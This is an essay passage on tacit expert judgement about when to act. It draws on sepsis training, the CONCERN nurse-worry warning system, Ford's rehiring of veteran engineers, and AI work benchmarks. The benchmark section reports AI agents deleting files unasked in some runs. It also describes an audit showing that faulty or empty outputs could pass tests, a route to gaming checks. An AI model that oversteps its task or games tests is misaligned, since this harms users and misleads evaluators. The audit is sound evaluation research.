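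*Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* (2016) describes how Patterson, Militello and colleagues used interviews to design training in recognising sepsis. They interviewed fourteen doctors, from interns to senior faculty, at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center, and built simulations in the hospital's training centre from the 23 incidents they collected. To reproduce cues that ordinary simulations leave out, the team wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice and used a voice modulator to make it sound like a toddler. Several doctors had described children who deteriorated slowly, so the team also started the scenarios earlier in the illness than usual. One scenario involved a heart rhythm problem that looks like sepsis, so that sepsis would not always be the right answer.

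Before the hospital adopted the scenarios, a study tested whether they separated experts from novices. Eighteen doctors each worked through three sepsis cases and one case without sepsis, and they recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 sepsis simulations. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with no difference or with novices doing better. The study did not test whether training on the scenarios improved anyone's performance.

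The evidence in Militello's thesis does not fully support her statement that the training has improved sepsis recognition and patient outcomes. Faculty reported that junior doctors had become better at spotting sepsis, and the hospital later had a series of missed cases in units that those doctors did not cover. Militello calls this a natural experiment but concedes that nobody can know for certain. Those units also had different patients and staff. In addition, three of every four test cases involved sepsis, so a doctor who suspected it every time would have done very well on the test but would raise many false alarms on a ward.

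Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, combined interviews with a survey designed to bring sepsis specialists to a consensus, and used both to decide what training for nursing students should cover. They have not yet reported whether the training works.

### Giving the interviews to an AI agent

AI systems can also use the same material. *BC Protocol* (2026) uses structured conversations between two experts to produce training data for language models, while *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) has models infer the knowledge from experts' behaviour instead. A commercial system goes furthest in turning interviews and work records into a reference an AI agent can consult during a task. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a September technical report by its developers at Shanghai Kupas Technology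 and Tongji University, describes the system.

The system breaks each case into six elements: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. For a mediator who handles workplace injuries, the context might be a construction worker seeking compensation, and one boundary is that a mediator cannot replace a court. Software then searches the material along nine dimensions, such as what the practitioner paid attention to, what she expected to happen and when she thought another check was needed. It files the results in six libraries, which hold rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, unusual cases and step-by-step skills.

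Much of this design concerns when a rule applies. If a practitioner says to verify the facts before assigning a cause, except in an emergency, the stored rule has to include the exception. If the agent does not know whether a mandatory condition holds, it must not act and has to ask or refer the matter to a person. A hotel could store "the boiler recovers within ten minutes" this way, along with when to stop relying on it.

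The developers tested the system with material from twenty practitioners in fields such as accounting, healthcare and emergency management, putting 177 questions to three versions of an AI agent. The version with only the underlying language model averaged 70.63 out of 100, the one that could also search the original documents and interviews averaged 79.75, and the one that used the structured libraries averaged 89.58. The injury mediator is the most informative case here because her material consisted only of two interview files. On her eight questions, the three versions scored 73.34, 80.80 and 90.58. Apparently the raw interviews helped, and organising them helped further.

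The company that sells the system ran this comparison and used a language model to grade every answer on seven dimensions, including correctness, depth of professional judgement and compliance with boundaries. The developers plan to add human evaluation later. A language model may well give high scores to thorough, well-organised answers, which the libraries are designed to produce, but an experienced mediator might not prefer them. People have also checked little of the stored knowledge. In the review records for eight practitioners, human reviewers had verified nine of the 818 candidate entries that the software had compared and scored.

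Even if mediators agreed with every score, the results would provide almost no information about timing, because none of the seven dimensions measures whether the agent acted at the right moment. The only reported time is how long the answers took, which averaged 57 seconds with the libraries and 16 without them. The developers list unnecessary refusals and the quality of escalation among their secondary measures, but report no results for either.

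The test's format also removes most of the need for judgement. One question asked whether an accident on a detour to collect a child could count as a workplace injury, what evidence the mediator would need, and in what order to address the disputed issues. This tests professional knowledge, including what to do first. But somebody has already noticed the problem and asked for a response, so the agent cannot show that it would have noticed the problem itself, or that it would have left a harmless one alone. An agent could explain why a guest who asks for a pharmacy at 2:20 might be ill, and still just text her the address when her message arrives between a boiler alert and a noise complaint.

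## Can the skill be learned from what experts do?

Instead of interviewing the old clerk, the manager could have his successor sit beside him for a month. She could also give several years of the desk's records to software that learns from examples. Neither method requires the clerk to explain anything, but both assume that he usually decides well and that his visible actions or the desk's records contain enough information to learn from.

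### When experience deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, mostly recorded how well such judgements work. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) expecting to disagree, but found they mostly agreed. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

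On this view, a hunch deserves trust only when the work is regular enough to offer cues to what is going on and the person has had a chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

Poker is regular enough to meet the first condition even though its outcomes are uncertain, because a skilled player makes better bets, though many of them still lose. A burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses, and a baby probably does too before an infection becomes obvious. A share price doesn't meet the condition, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust an experienced nurse's hunch about a baby more than a trader's hunch about a share.

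People's confidence in their judgments is a poor guide to how accurate those judgments are. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Experience can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. Many did develop typhoid because he was spreading it, so his hunches seemed correct.

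The same person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. In a review of research on expertise, nurses, physicians and auditors appeared among both the professions that perform well and those that perform badly. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. The clerk's long experience might make him an excellent judge of the boiler but only an average judge of sick guests.

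### Prevented problems leave no evidence

The boiler meets both conditions, because the clerk soon sees whether he was right to leave it alone. But he might see only a few sick guests a year, and how he responds to them can hide the outcome he would need to learn from.

Suppose a hotel clerk calls a guest who sounds unwell and persuades her to see a doctor, and the next morning she is fine. Either the doctor prevented something serious or there was nothing to prevent, and the clerk may never find out which. If he doesn't call and she falls ill after checking out, he probably won't hear about that either. He is sure to learn of his mistake only if she collapses in the hotel. After one such night he will call guests more often, and unless they complain, he will have little reason to stop.

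The neonatal nurses in Militello's study face the same difficulty. If staff stop a baby's feeds at the first signs of bowel disease and the baby recovers, the nurse may not be able to tell whether she caught the disease early or raised a false alarm. She could work on the unit for twenty years and still get little reliable feedback on the calls that matter most.

Software that learns from past outcomes has this problem too. A patient whom a nurse rescued early can look the same in the records as one who was never in danger, so a program trained to predict emergencies may treat the nurse's worry as a false alarm.

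A program can instead learn to predict the expert's decisions. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each clinician's judgments, weighting the test's eleven scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the fact that people often judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer.

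A copy of an expert's judgment can be better than the expert's own, at least when every case is described by the same eleven numbers and no one has to notice that a person might be ill.

### Reading worry in nurses' records

Hospital records contain traces of what staff notice. A worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often than the rules require, write a comment beside a reading or hold back a scheduled drug. *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) gives the example of a white blood cell count taken at two in the morning. Even if the result is normal, somebody had a reason to want it at that hour.

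An early warning system called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), looks for these traces. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes how a version of it works. The software counts how often nurses record vital signs such as heart rate, but does not use the readings. It counts fifteen kinds of entry and action, separating those made at usual times from those made at unusual times. It also searches nursing notes for 21 topics, including chest pain and general concern, and takes account of the time and date.

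A model trained on past hospital stays uses all this to estimate the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. The estimate updates hourly and appears as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. The system sounds no alarm because the clinicians who helped design it did not want another interruption.

Counting nurses' comments about blood oxygen can reveal more about a patient than the readings do. A patient's oxygen level may stay normal only because the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen supply. A doctor who glances at the reading sees nothing wrong, but nurses told the researchers that they use comments to draw attention to this situation. The comment icon lets the rest of the team see the risk that the nurse already knows about.

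The system's developers say it predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other warning scores. The researchers compared how strongly a high score pointed to trouble at various times in the future. A red icon was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high score on two standard systems based on vital signs was about an event six hours away. The 42 hours is the difference between those two times, and it does not mean that each patient's warning comes 42 hours sooner.

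The prediction is also partly circular. A patient counted as deteriorating if he died, had a cardiac arrest or developed sepsis, or if staff called the rapid response team or moved him unexpectedly to intensive care. The last two are decisions that worried nurses help bring about, so the model may to some extent have learned that patients whose nurses are worried soon get more help.

### What happened when doctors could see it

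A randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 tested whether the icons help patients. The trial's preprint, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues' *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), covers 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units in four hospitals from two American health systems. Half of the units, chosen at random, showed the icons to staff, and the other 37 carried on as usual.

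On the units with icons, a patient's risk of dying at any given point in the stay was 35.6% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 47%. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with icons and 0.95% without, a difference of about one death for every 250 patients. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, and the trial found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its average stays, 157.9 and 172.7 hours, differ by only 8.6%.

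In one contrary result, patients on the units with icons had a 24.9% higher risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care. Rossetti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that patients got help sooner, and two follow-up analyses are consistent with this. *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers* (Cato, Dykes and colleagues) covers 1,013 stays with such a transfer. Patients from units with icons were less likely to die and went home sooner. Columbia DBMI's project page, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, summarises an analysis of 54 patients who later developed sepsis. Those whom staff transferred sooner after their score rose were more likely to survive.

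But some of the extra transfers may have been false alarms. If the icons led doctors to move patients who would have recovered on the ward, those patients would tend to survive and go home early, making the transferred group look healthier. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, praised the trial in CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, but asked, "was that rescue ever going to be needed?" Nobody can answer that for a particular patient, and the trial can only show that the icons seem to have done more good than harm across all patients. Unnecessary transfers still take up beds, and Liu, reviewing the trial for doctors, advised hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

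The way the researchers counted deaths complicates this further, because they followed each patient only until the first bad event. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there would apparently count as a transfer, not a death. If the icons caused staff to transfer dying patients sooner, the death count would fall even if nobody had been saved. The lower death rate among transferred patients makes this unlikely to explain the whole result. Counting all deaths in each group, including those that followed another bad event, would settle the matter.

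The trial also compared the icons with no icons, so it cannot separate the value of the nurses' worry from the value of training staff and showing them any reasonable warning.

### How much does the worry add?

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tried to measure the contribution of the nurses' records alone. They used data on 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. Nurses had recorded blood pressure an average of 35 times for patients who went on to die or have a cardiac arrest, and 22 times for the others.

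The researchers compared three ways of predicting a death or cardiac arrest twelve hours ahead: a standard score based on vital signs, the frequency of nurses' entries alone, and the two combined. About 3% of patients in the samples they tested deteriorated, so a flag placed at random would be right about 3% of the time.

| What the prediction uses | Deteriorating patients flagged | Flags that were correct | F-measure | AUC |
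|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| How often nurses made entries | 23% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The share of flags that were correct is called the positive predictive value. The F-measure combines the first two columns:

F = 2 × (share flagged × share correct) ÷ (share flagged + share correct)

It is high only when both shares are high. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated gets a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

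The count of entries predicts about as well as the vital signs, even though it contains no medical readings. The outcome is death or cardiac arrest, which avoids the circularity of using nurses' worry to predict their own calls for help. But even the combined model missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated, and about three in four of its flags were wrong.

The improvement from 0.16 to 0.25 probably overstates what nurses' worry adds. For vital signs alone, Wan and colleagues used a standard score with a fixed cut-off. For the combined model, they fitted the weights for both the vital signs and the nurses' entries to the data, so some of the gain may come from better weights. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer because both models use fitted weights, but it measures what vital signs add to nurses' entries, not what the entries add to vital signs.

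This model was also simpler than the one in the trial. The database had no clock times, so the model could not distinguish a measurement at two in the morning from one at noon. And nurses in intensive care measure every patient often, so the frequency of measurements may reveal less about which patients worry them.

Worry shows up in the messages clinicians send one another as well as in nurses' records. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* found that these messages help to predict which patients will get worse, and that they contain information the standard scores miss.

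### The system still needs the nurses

CONCERN detects when a nurse is worried, but it has not learned to recognize in a patient what worries the nurse. Sarah Rossetti, the lead researcher, acknowledges in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that CONCERN "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" of nurses.

A hotel could build something similar. Suppose the clerk opens the couple's booking three times in the ten minutes after the text from room 308. Software could detect this and put a yellow mark beside the room on the manager's screen, even if nobody had written a rule about pharmacies. But if the hotel then let the software run the desk alone, no clerk would open the booking and the mark would never appear.

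The signal could also weaken while the nurses are still there. The trial's protocol, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues' *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), warns that staff might overlook patients with a green icon. A nurse who checks such a patient less often because of the icon makes fewer entries, which helps keep the icon green. Staff were trained to treat the score as one of several sources of information. The trial lasted a year at each site, which may be too short to reveal a slow loss of vigilance.

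Other changes would alter the signal without changing how worried anyone is. Gleason points out that recording habits differ between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that on a hectic shift nurses may enter readings long after taking them. A nurse may also take an extra reading because a relative came to get her or a doctor asked for it. Once nurses know that extra entries turn an icon yellow, some may add entries to get a doctor's attention. That might be a good use of the system, but those entries would mean something different from the ones the model learned from.

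### Passing on good workers' habits

CONCERN passes one person's judgement about one patient to her colleagues. A study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, published in 2025, suggests that software can also pass on habits that a new worker can use with every customer. They studied an AI assistant that helped people provide technical support to businesses by proposing replies. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, summarises an early version of the study that covered 5,179 support workers. With the assistant, workers got more done, customers were happier and fewer workers quit. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, and the most skilled gained little or nothing.

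The researchers also analysed what the workers wrote, and found that less skilled workers who used the assistant came to communicate more like highly skilled ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this finding as consistent with the software spreading better workers' practices. That caution is warranted because a worker can write like an expert without having an expert's judgment. The Alibaba experiment also found signs that an assistant can disrupt the work of top performers.

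Even so, a new hotel clerk with such an assistant might answer guests much as the old clerk did, without anyone having written down how he did it. But the study mainly measured how many problems workers resolved per hour, and each problem began when a customer asked for help. Like the questions about workplace injuries, it didn't test whether the software could notice an unreported problem or leave a harmless one alone. A person also read every suggestion and decided whether to use it, so the software never had to choose between replying and waiting.

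### Many rules fit the same behaviour

Even a complete record of a good worker's actions would not show which rule produced them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) calls recovering an expert's method from observation "ill-posed", because many accounts of the method fit any finite set of observations. Weber and Taneja design AI agents that gain authority as they prove themselves. Their system handles only work done in text, where they expect fewer accounts to fit.

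Suppose the hotel's log shows that the old clerk ignored two hundred boiler alerts, and that the pressure recovered within ten minutes each time. His rule may have been "Ignore the boiler", "Ignore it for ten minutes, then wake the manager", or "Ignore it unless the night is freezing." All three fit the log. They lead to different actions only on a night when the pressure stays low or the pipes might freeze, which is when following the right rule matters most.

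The number of possible rules grows quickly. If the decision to wake the manager depends on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the message comes from a guest and whether it is after midnight, those facts can combine in 2⁵, or 32, ways. A log with examples of twenty combinations leaves twelve unseen, and for each of those the rule could be to wake her or not. So even if the clerk made the same decision every time a given combination came up, 2¹², or 4,096, rules fit the log.

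A learner therefore has to choose between rules for reasons that are not in the log. Choosing the simplest rule is often sensible, but here the simplest rule is "Ignore the boiler." A new clerk would probably do better, because she knows that boilers can break and that cold guests complain. An AI agent trained on a lot of text may know this too. Neither can tell from the log how often this manager is willing to be woken.

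The log is also least informative about restraint, since a clerk who waits on purpose may leave the same blank line as one who is not paying attention. Hospital records have a similar weakness. Rossetti and colleagues note the difficulty that an expert's actions can't always be told apart from an inexperienced person's. One nurse may check a patient four times in an hour because she has noticed something subtle, and another because she is new and anxious about every patient.

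More nights of the same kind would not help much, because they would mostly repeat the twenty combinations already in the log. The manager could learn more by asking the old clerk what he would do in the other twelve, such as a low-pressure alert that has already lasted fifteen minutes on a freezing night. His answers would rule out many of the 4,096 rules, if he would really do what he says.

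## Why do employers and benchmark designers overlook it?

The manager can question the old clerk or study his records only if she already knows that the night job depends on judgement about when to act. She could easily miss this, because the usual ways of describing and measuring a job leave that judgement out.

### Job descriptions list tasks and outputs

An advertisement for a night clerk would probably list tasks whose results the hotel can count, such as checking in late arrivals, answering messages and preparing the morning's bills. It would probably leave out knowing which problems are serious enough to wake the manager.

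Rory Sutherland, an advertising executive, calls the resulting mistake the "doorman fallacy" in his book *Alchemy* (2019). In his example, a hotel defines its doorman's job as opening the door, so it installs an automatic door and saves his wages. It then discovers that he also hailed taxis, recognised regular guests and kept an eye on who came in. The story illustrates how a narrow job description can make a loss look like a saving, but it doesn't show how often employers make this mistake, and plenty of hotels manage well with automatic doors.

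National job databases have the same weakness. O\*NET, the US government's occupation database, describes each job as a list of tasks, and researchers often use it to estimate how much of a job AI could do. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), which covers 19,281 tasks across nearly 900 occupations, points out that one task often contains several kinds of work. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes collecting the client's documents, calculating taxable income, checking the return and talking to the client.

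They therefore had a language model split the tasks into 99,157 smaller ones. Language models then rated, among other things, whether people keep an advantage at each one because it requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgement. But the models had to infer tacit skill from short descriptions that may not hint at it. The tax preparer's smaller tasks also all begin after a client has asked for a return, and none of them covers noticing a problem the client hasn't asked about, as a good preparer might.

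*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 kinds of work, such as analysis, design and record-keeping. It defines each kind by what the work changes and what it produces, so deciding to leave something alone cannot be a separate kind. The closest match is probably emergency response, with 212 statements, or 1.7% of the total. Inspection, troubleshooting and most of the other kinds can also involve deciding when to act, so the 1.7% doesn't measure how much judgement jobs require.

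The anthropologist Julian Orr observed Xerox's photocopier technicians at work for *Talking About Machines* (1996). Xerox supplied manuals with step-by-step diagnoses, but the technicians often met faults that the manuals did not cover. They worked these out partly by telling each other stories about earlier repairs, often over meals, when a supervisor might have thought they were taking a break. Orr's study is good evidence that Xerox's description of the job left out work that the job required, though it did not measure how many more machines would have stayed broken without the stories.

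### Restraint and prevention leave nothing to count

When the night clerk decides not to wake the manager, the log barely shows it, so an owner looking for savings might think the clerk was idle. A worse clerk who woke the manager three times for nothing would have three more entries and might look busier and more conscientious.

Prevention is just as easy to overlook. A clerk who wakes the manager in time for the coach party's breakfast attracts less attention than one who forgets and then copes well by feeding forty angry passengers from the vending machine. In Ford (2026), the carmaker's account of its recent quality improvements, chief supply chain officer Liz Door says "It's easy to celebrate heroes fixing problems", but she would rather celebrate having no defects.

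Employers sometimes see this hidden contribution only when workers withdraw it. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by doing exactly what their contracts and the rulebook require, and the work usually slows down. This suggests the organisation normally relies on them to do more than the rules require, or to ignore some of the rules. But workers in a dispute want to cause delay and may choose the slowest reading of each rule, and they often refuse overtime. Employers therefore can't tell from the slowdown how much of the loss comes from missing judgement.

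### Tests start after somebody has done the noticing

Someone who wants to test a worker needs examples of the work, and finished work is the easiest to find. A company has files of old reports, solved customer problems and completed projects, all of which somebody decided were worth doing. The files contain no trace of projects that nobody realised were necessary, and usually none of projects that somebody wisely declined to start.

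The test writer then has to include the relevant facts to make the question answerable. A question for night clerks might read, "A guest returned early from dinner, leaning on his wife's arm. At 2:20 she texts to ask for a pharmacy. What do you do?" Almost anyone would offer to help, because the writer has already done the difficult part of the clerk's job, which is to pick those two facts out of everything that happened in the hotel that evening and connect them.

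Hua and colleagues make a similar point about tests for AI. Writing a review from documents that somebody has already selected is different work from finding those documents in an archive. Hiring tests often have the same weakness because they also give candidates pre-selected evidence.

### What went wrong at Ford

Ford is a recent example of an employer that says it undervalued experience. In June 2026 its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters that the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* also quotes Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering. He said Ford had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce good cars, and that it had paid too little attention to engineers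 who had been through many product cycles. TechSpot adds that much of what those engineers knew was undocumented and had not reached the AI tools' training data by the time they left.

Over three years, Ford added about 350 veteran engineers. They train younger staff, reprogram the AI tools and run compulsory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory. According to Ford, they have no daily production schedule to meet. In effect, the company has set aside staff and regular time for preventing failures.

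If the executives are right, the design requirements specified what a part had to do but left out much of what experienced engineers knew about how such parts fail. Job descriptions have the same fault. A design reviewer also has to notice problems unprompted, because nobody can tell her in advance which detail will cause trouble. Ford's AI cameras have a more defined job, because somebody has already decided what they should check. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a system that inspects items such as hose and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator when it finds a fault.

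This contrast makes it plausible that Ford overlooked judgement about when to act. But the executives spoke of experience in general, and the press reports give no example of a fault that a veteran caught and the software missed.

It is also unclear how many of the engineers had worked at Ford before. TTNews reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. In a later statement, quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company says it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Neither account shows that Ford had dismissed these engineers because it thought AI could do their jobs. Ford has over 5,000 fewer workers than in 2020, according to Sellers's *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (2026), but people leave a carmaker for many reasons.

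The main evidence that the change worked is a survey of new-car owners. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's study (2026), with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before. The industry as a whole improved less than half as much, from 192 to 175.

Ford's quality gains could have many causes besides the veterans. In 2023 Ford merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one leader and replaced about two-thirds of the senior managers in those areas. It also began working with suppliers earlier in the design of each car. Its biggest gain was in infotainment, the screens and software in the dashboard, which the company credits to better software. TechSpot reports that Ford set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests. Ford also told the Associated Press that AI had been "an important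 part of our quality gains", alongside its staff's expertise (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). Because these changes overlapped, the ranking can't show how much the veterans contributed.

JD Power also counts only problems in the first 90 days of ownership, but a poor design may take years to fail. Ford still recalls more vehicles than any other carmaker in America. Galhotra says recalls are a lagging indicator and expects them to fall as newer models replace older ones. That is reasonable, but it means the best test of the design reviews hasn't happened yet.

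### Do other employers change their minds?

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. According to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026), the company realised that customers still wanted access to a person. Some might want that even if the chatbot's decisions were just as good, so the change may have had little to do with tacit judgement.

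Two surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but both sponsors benefit from that conclusion. Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, surveyed hiring managers in the United States and Canada. Just under one in three of those who had cut a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one. Their most common reasons were that AI needed more supervision and quality control than expected, and that they still needed people who could manage relationships and knew the organisation. The second reason may well include tacit knowledge, but the survey does not isolate judgement about when to act.

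The other sponsor, SHL, sells employment tests. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) summarises SHL's online survey of 2,036 employed adults, in which 19% of the Americans and 13% of the British said that an employer had laid them off or replaced them because of AI and later asked them back. The survey relied on workers' own accounts of why they lost their jobs, and it counted people who were asked back whether or not they were rehired.

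The American figure also seems too high. It would mean that nearly one in five employed people had lost a job to AI and then had the same employer ask them back. Dominski and colleagues found that, between 2023 and 2026, the American occupations most exposed to advances in AI did not lose employment or have higher unemployment than the others. Some people could have left and returned without changing the totals, but probably not that many.

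Bussewitz writes that nobody really knows how common reversals are, partly because companies seldom advertise them. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her that employers who replace people with AI often miss work outside the formal job description, such as sensing a colleague's mood or calling an impromptu meeting. This is close to the doorman fallacy, though one analyst's impression cannot show how much of the rehiring that fallacy explains.

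### What AI work benchmarks give the agent

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, now include realistic office work. Three of the best known are the Remote Labor Index, Mercor's APEX-Agents, and OpenAI's GDPval, which draws on the work of 44 occupations.

| Benchmark | What the AI agent gets | What the graders check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional role, a task and a description of the document or spreadsheet to produce | Whether experts prefer the result to a human professional's |
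| APEX-Agents | One request, inside a simulated project with email, a calendar and about 166 files | Whether the result meets every item on a short list of essential criteria |
| Remote Labor Index | The brief for a real freelance project that a client paid for | Whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's |

In all three, the AI agent starts with a request. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had bankers, consultants and lawyers spend five to ten days acting out each project to make the setting realistic. They took roles such as partner and associate, sent emails, did research and worked out what to deliver to the client. Once a project was complete, the experts wrote 8 to 20 tasks based on its files. So people had already decided what needed doing before any AI agent started work.

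One task asks for a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and specifies which share price and which earnings figure to use. The AI agent has to find both figures in the project's files, which takes more searching than a typical exam question. But the designers made sure that every project contained all the necessary files, so the agent never has to realise that something is missing.

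Before writing the tasks, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals in the same three fields. These professionals reported spending 47% of their time on core activities, with the rest going to communication, meetings, administration, learning and unproductive time. The designers used the professionals' descriptions of their core activities to guide the tasks. This is a sensible way to find valuable work, but people probably learn much of what they should work on next from meetings and conversations.

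Vidgen and colleagues did check for one kind of overreach, which was deleting files. No task required this, but AI agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs. They reported these deletions separately because the main score depends only on whether the result meets the essential criteria.

### A flaw in the test or a limit on its claims?

Hua and colleagues propose that every work benchmark come with a one-page record of four things. They illustrate the record with a task from APEX-SWE, another Mercor benchmark, which tests software engineering.

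| Field | Question | The APEX-SWE task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which kind of work does the task stand for? | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | What does the AI agent receive, and where in the workflow does it start and stop? | A file of users, login details and a simulated storage service. It starts from a written request and stops before anyone puts the script into use |
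| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | A working script, and an uploaded file whose rows match the original |
| Evaluated result | Which parts of that does the score check? | The script runs and puts a correctly formatted file, with something in it, in the right place |

Comparing the last two rows shows that no test checks whether the uploaded rows match the original. Hua and colleagues demonstrated this with three faulty scripts. One uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, but one extra check caught them all.

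The researchers then examined the tests for all 25 public APEX-SWE tasks that involve connecting business systems. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything that should have come from the source data, in 10 they checked only some of it, and in 3 they checked none of it. An AI agent could therefore pass 13 of the 25 tasks with altered data.

In one of these tasks, the AI agent has to archive records from a customer support system. A script could pass all 14 tests by uploading an empty file and reporting that it had archived nothing, without ever looking at the system. A careful worker would hand in much the same file if nothing needed archiving. The tests would have to check the support system as well as the file to tell whether the agent had good reason to archive nothing or had never looked.

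Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25, a kappa of 0.73. For most tasks they only read the test code, but in two they confirmed the weakness by running scripts. The audit shows what the tests would accept, but does not establish that any AI agent got its score this way. If most agents did the work as asked, the published scores may still be roughly right.

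Hua and colleagues separate such flaws from limits by asking where a requirement comes from. If it comes from the task's instructions or the designers' claims about the benchmark, and the score doesn't account for it, they call the omission an evaluation gap. The designers should then add a check or narrow their claims. If the requirement comes only from how the job works in practice, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is still valid for the designers' claims, but nobody should use it to support broader ones.

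One GDPval task has both an evaluation gap and a scope boundary. The AI agent has to write a tool that helps government staff assess the risk of giving a grant to an applicant. The instructions require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the published marking scheme does not check this, which is an evaluation gap. In a real grants office, somebody would also have to approve the tool and file it. GDPval was never presented as a test of those steps, so leaving them out is only a scope boundary.

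By the same rule, leaving out noticing is usually a limit of these benchmarks, not a flaw. Their designers also have a good reason to begin with a request, because every AI agent then gets the same task and graders know what a finished one should contain. To test noticing, they would need long stretches of work in which nothing needs doing, and a defensible answer for each moment when the agent could have acted. Some newer benchmarks of timing are attempts to do this.

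The rule is harder to apply when a benchmark's claims are vague. For example, Vidgen and colleagues criticise earlier tests for failing to "capture how professionals work day-to-day". A reader could reasonably infer that APEX-Agents does capture this, including how professionals decide what to work on.

### What rising scores leave open

Scores on assigned work have risen quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of the same name at high effort. The other models with a score in the company's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

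The launch results for the other two benchmarks are older. In September 2025, experts rated 47.6% of the leading model's work on GDPval as at least as good as a human expert's. In January 2026, the best AI agent on APEX-Agents completed 24.0% of tasks when given one attempt at each. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is strong evidence that AI agents have become much better at completing projects. In a job where nobody assigns the projects, however, the result depends on two things:

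share of needed projects done well = share noticed × share of noticed projects done well

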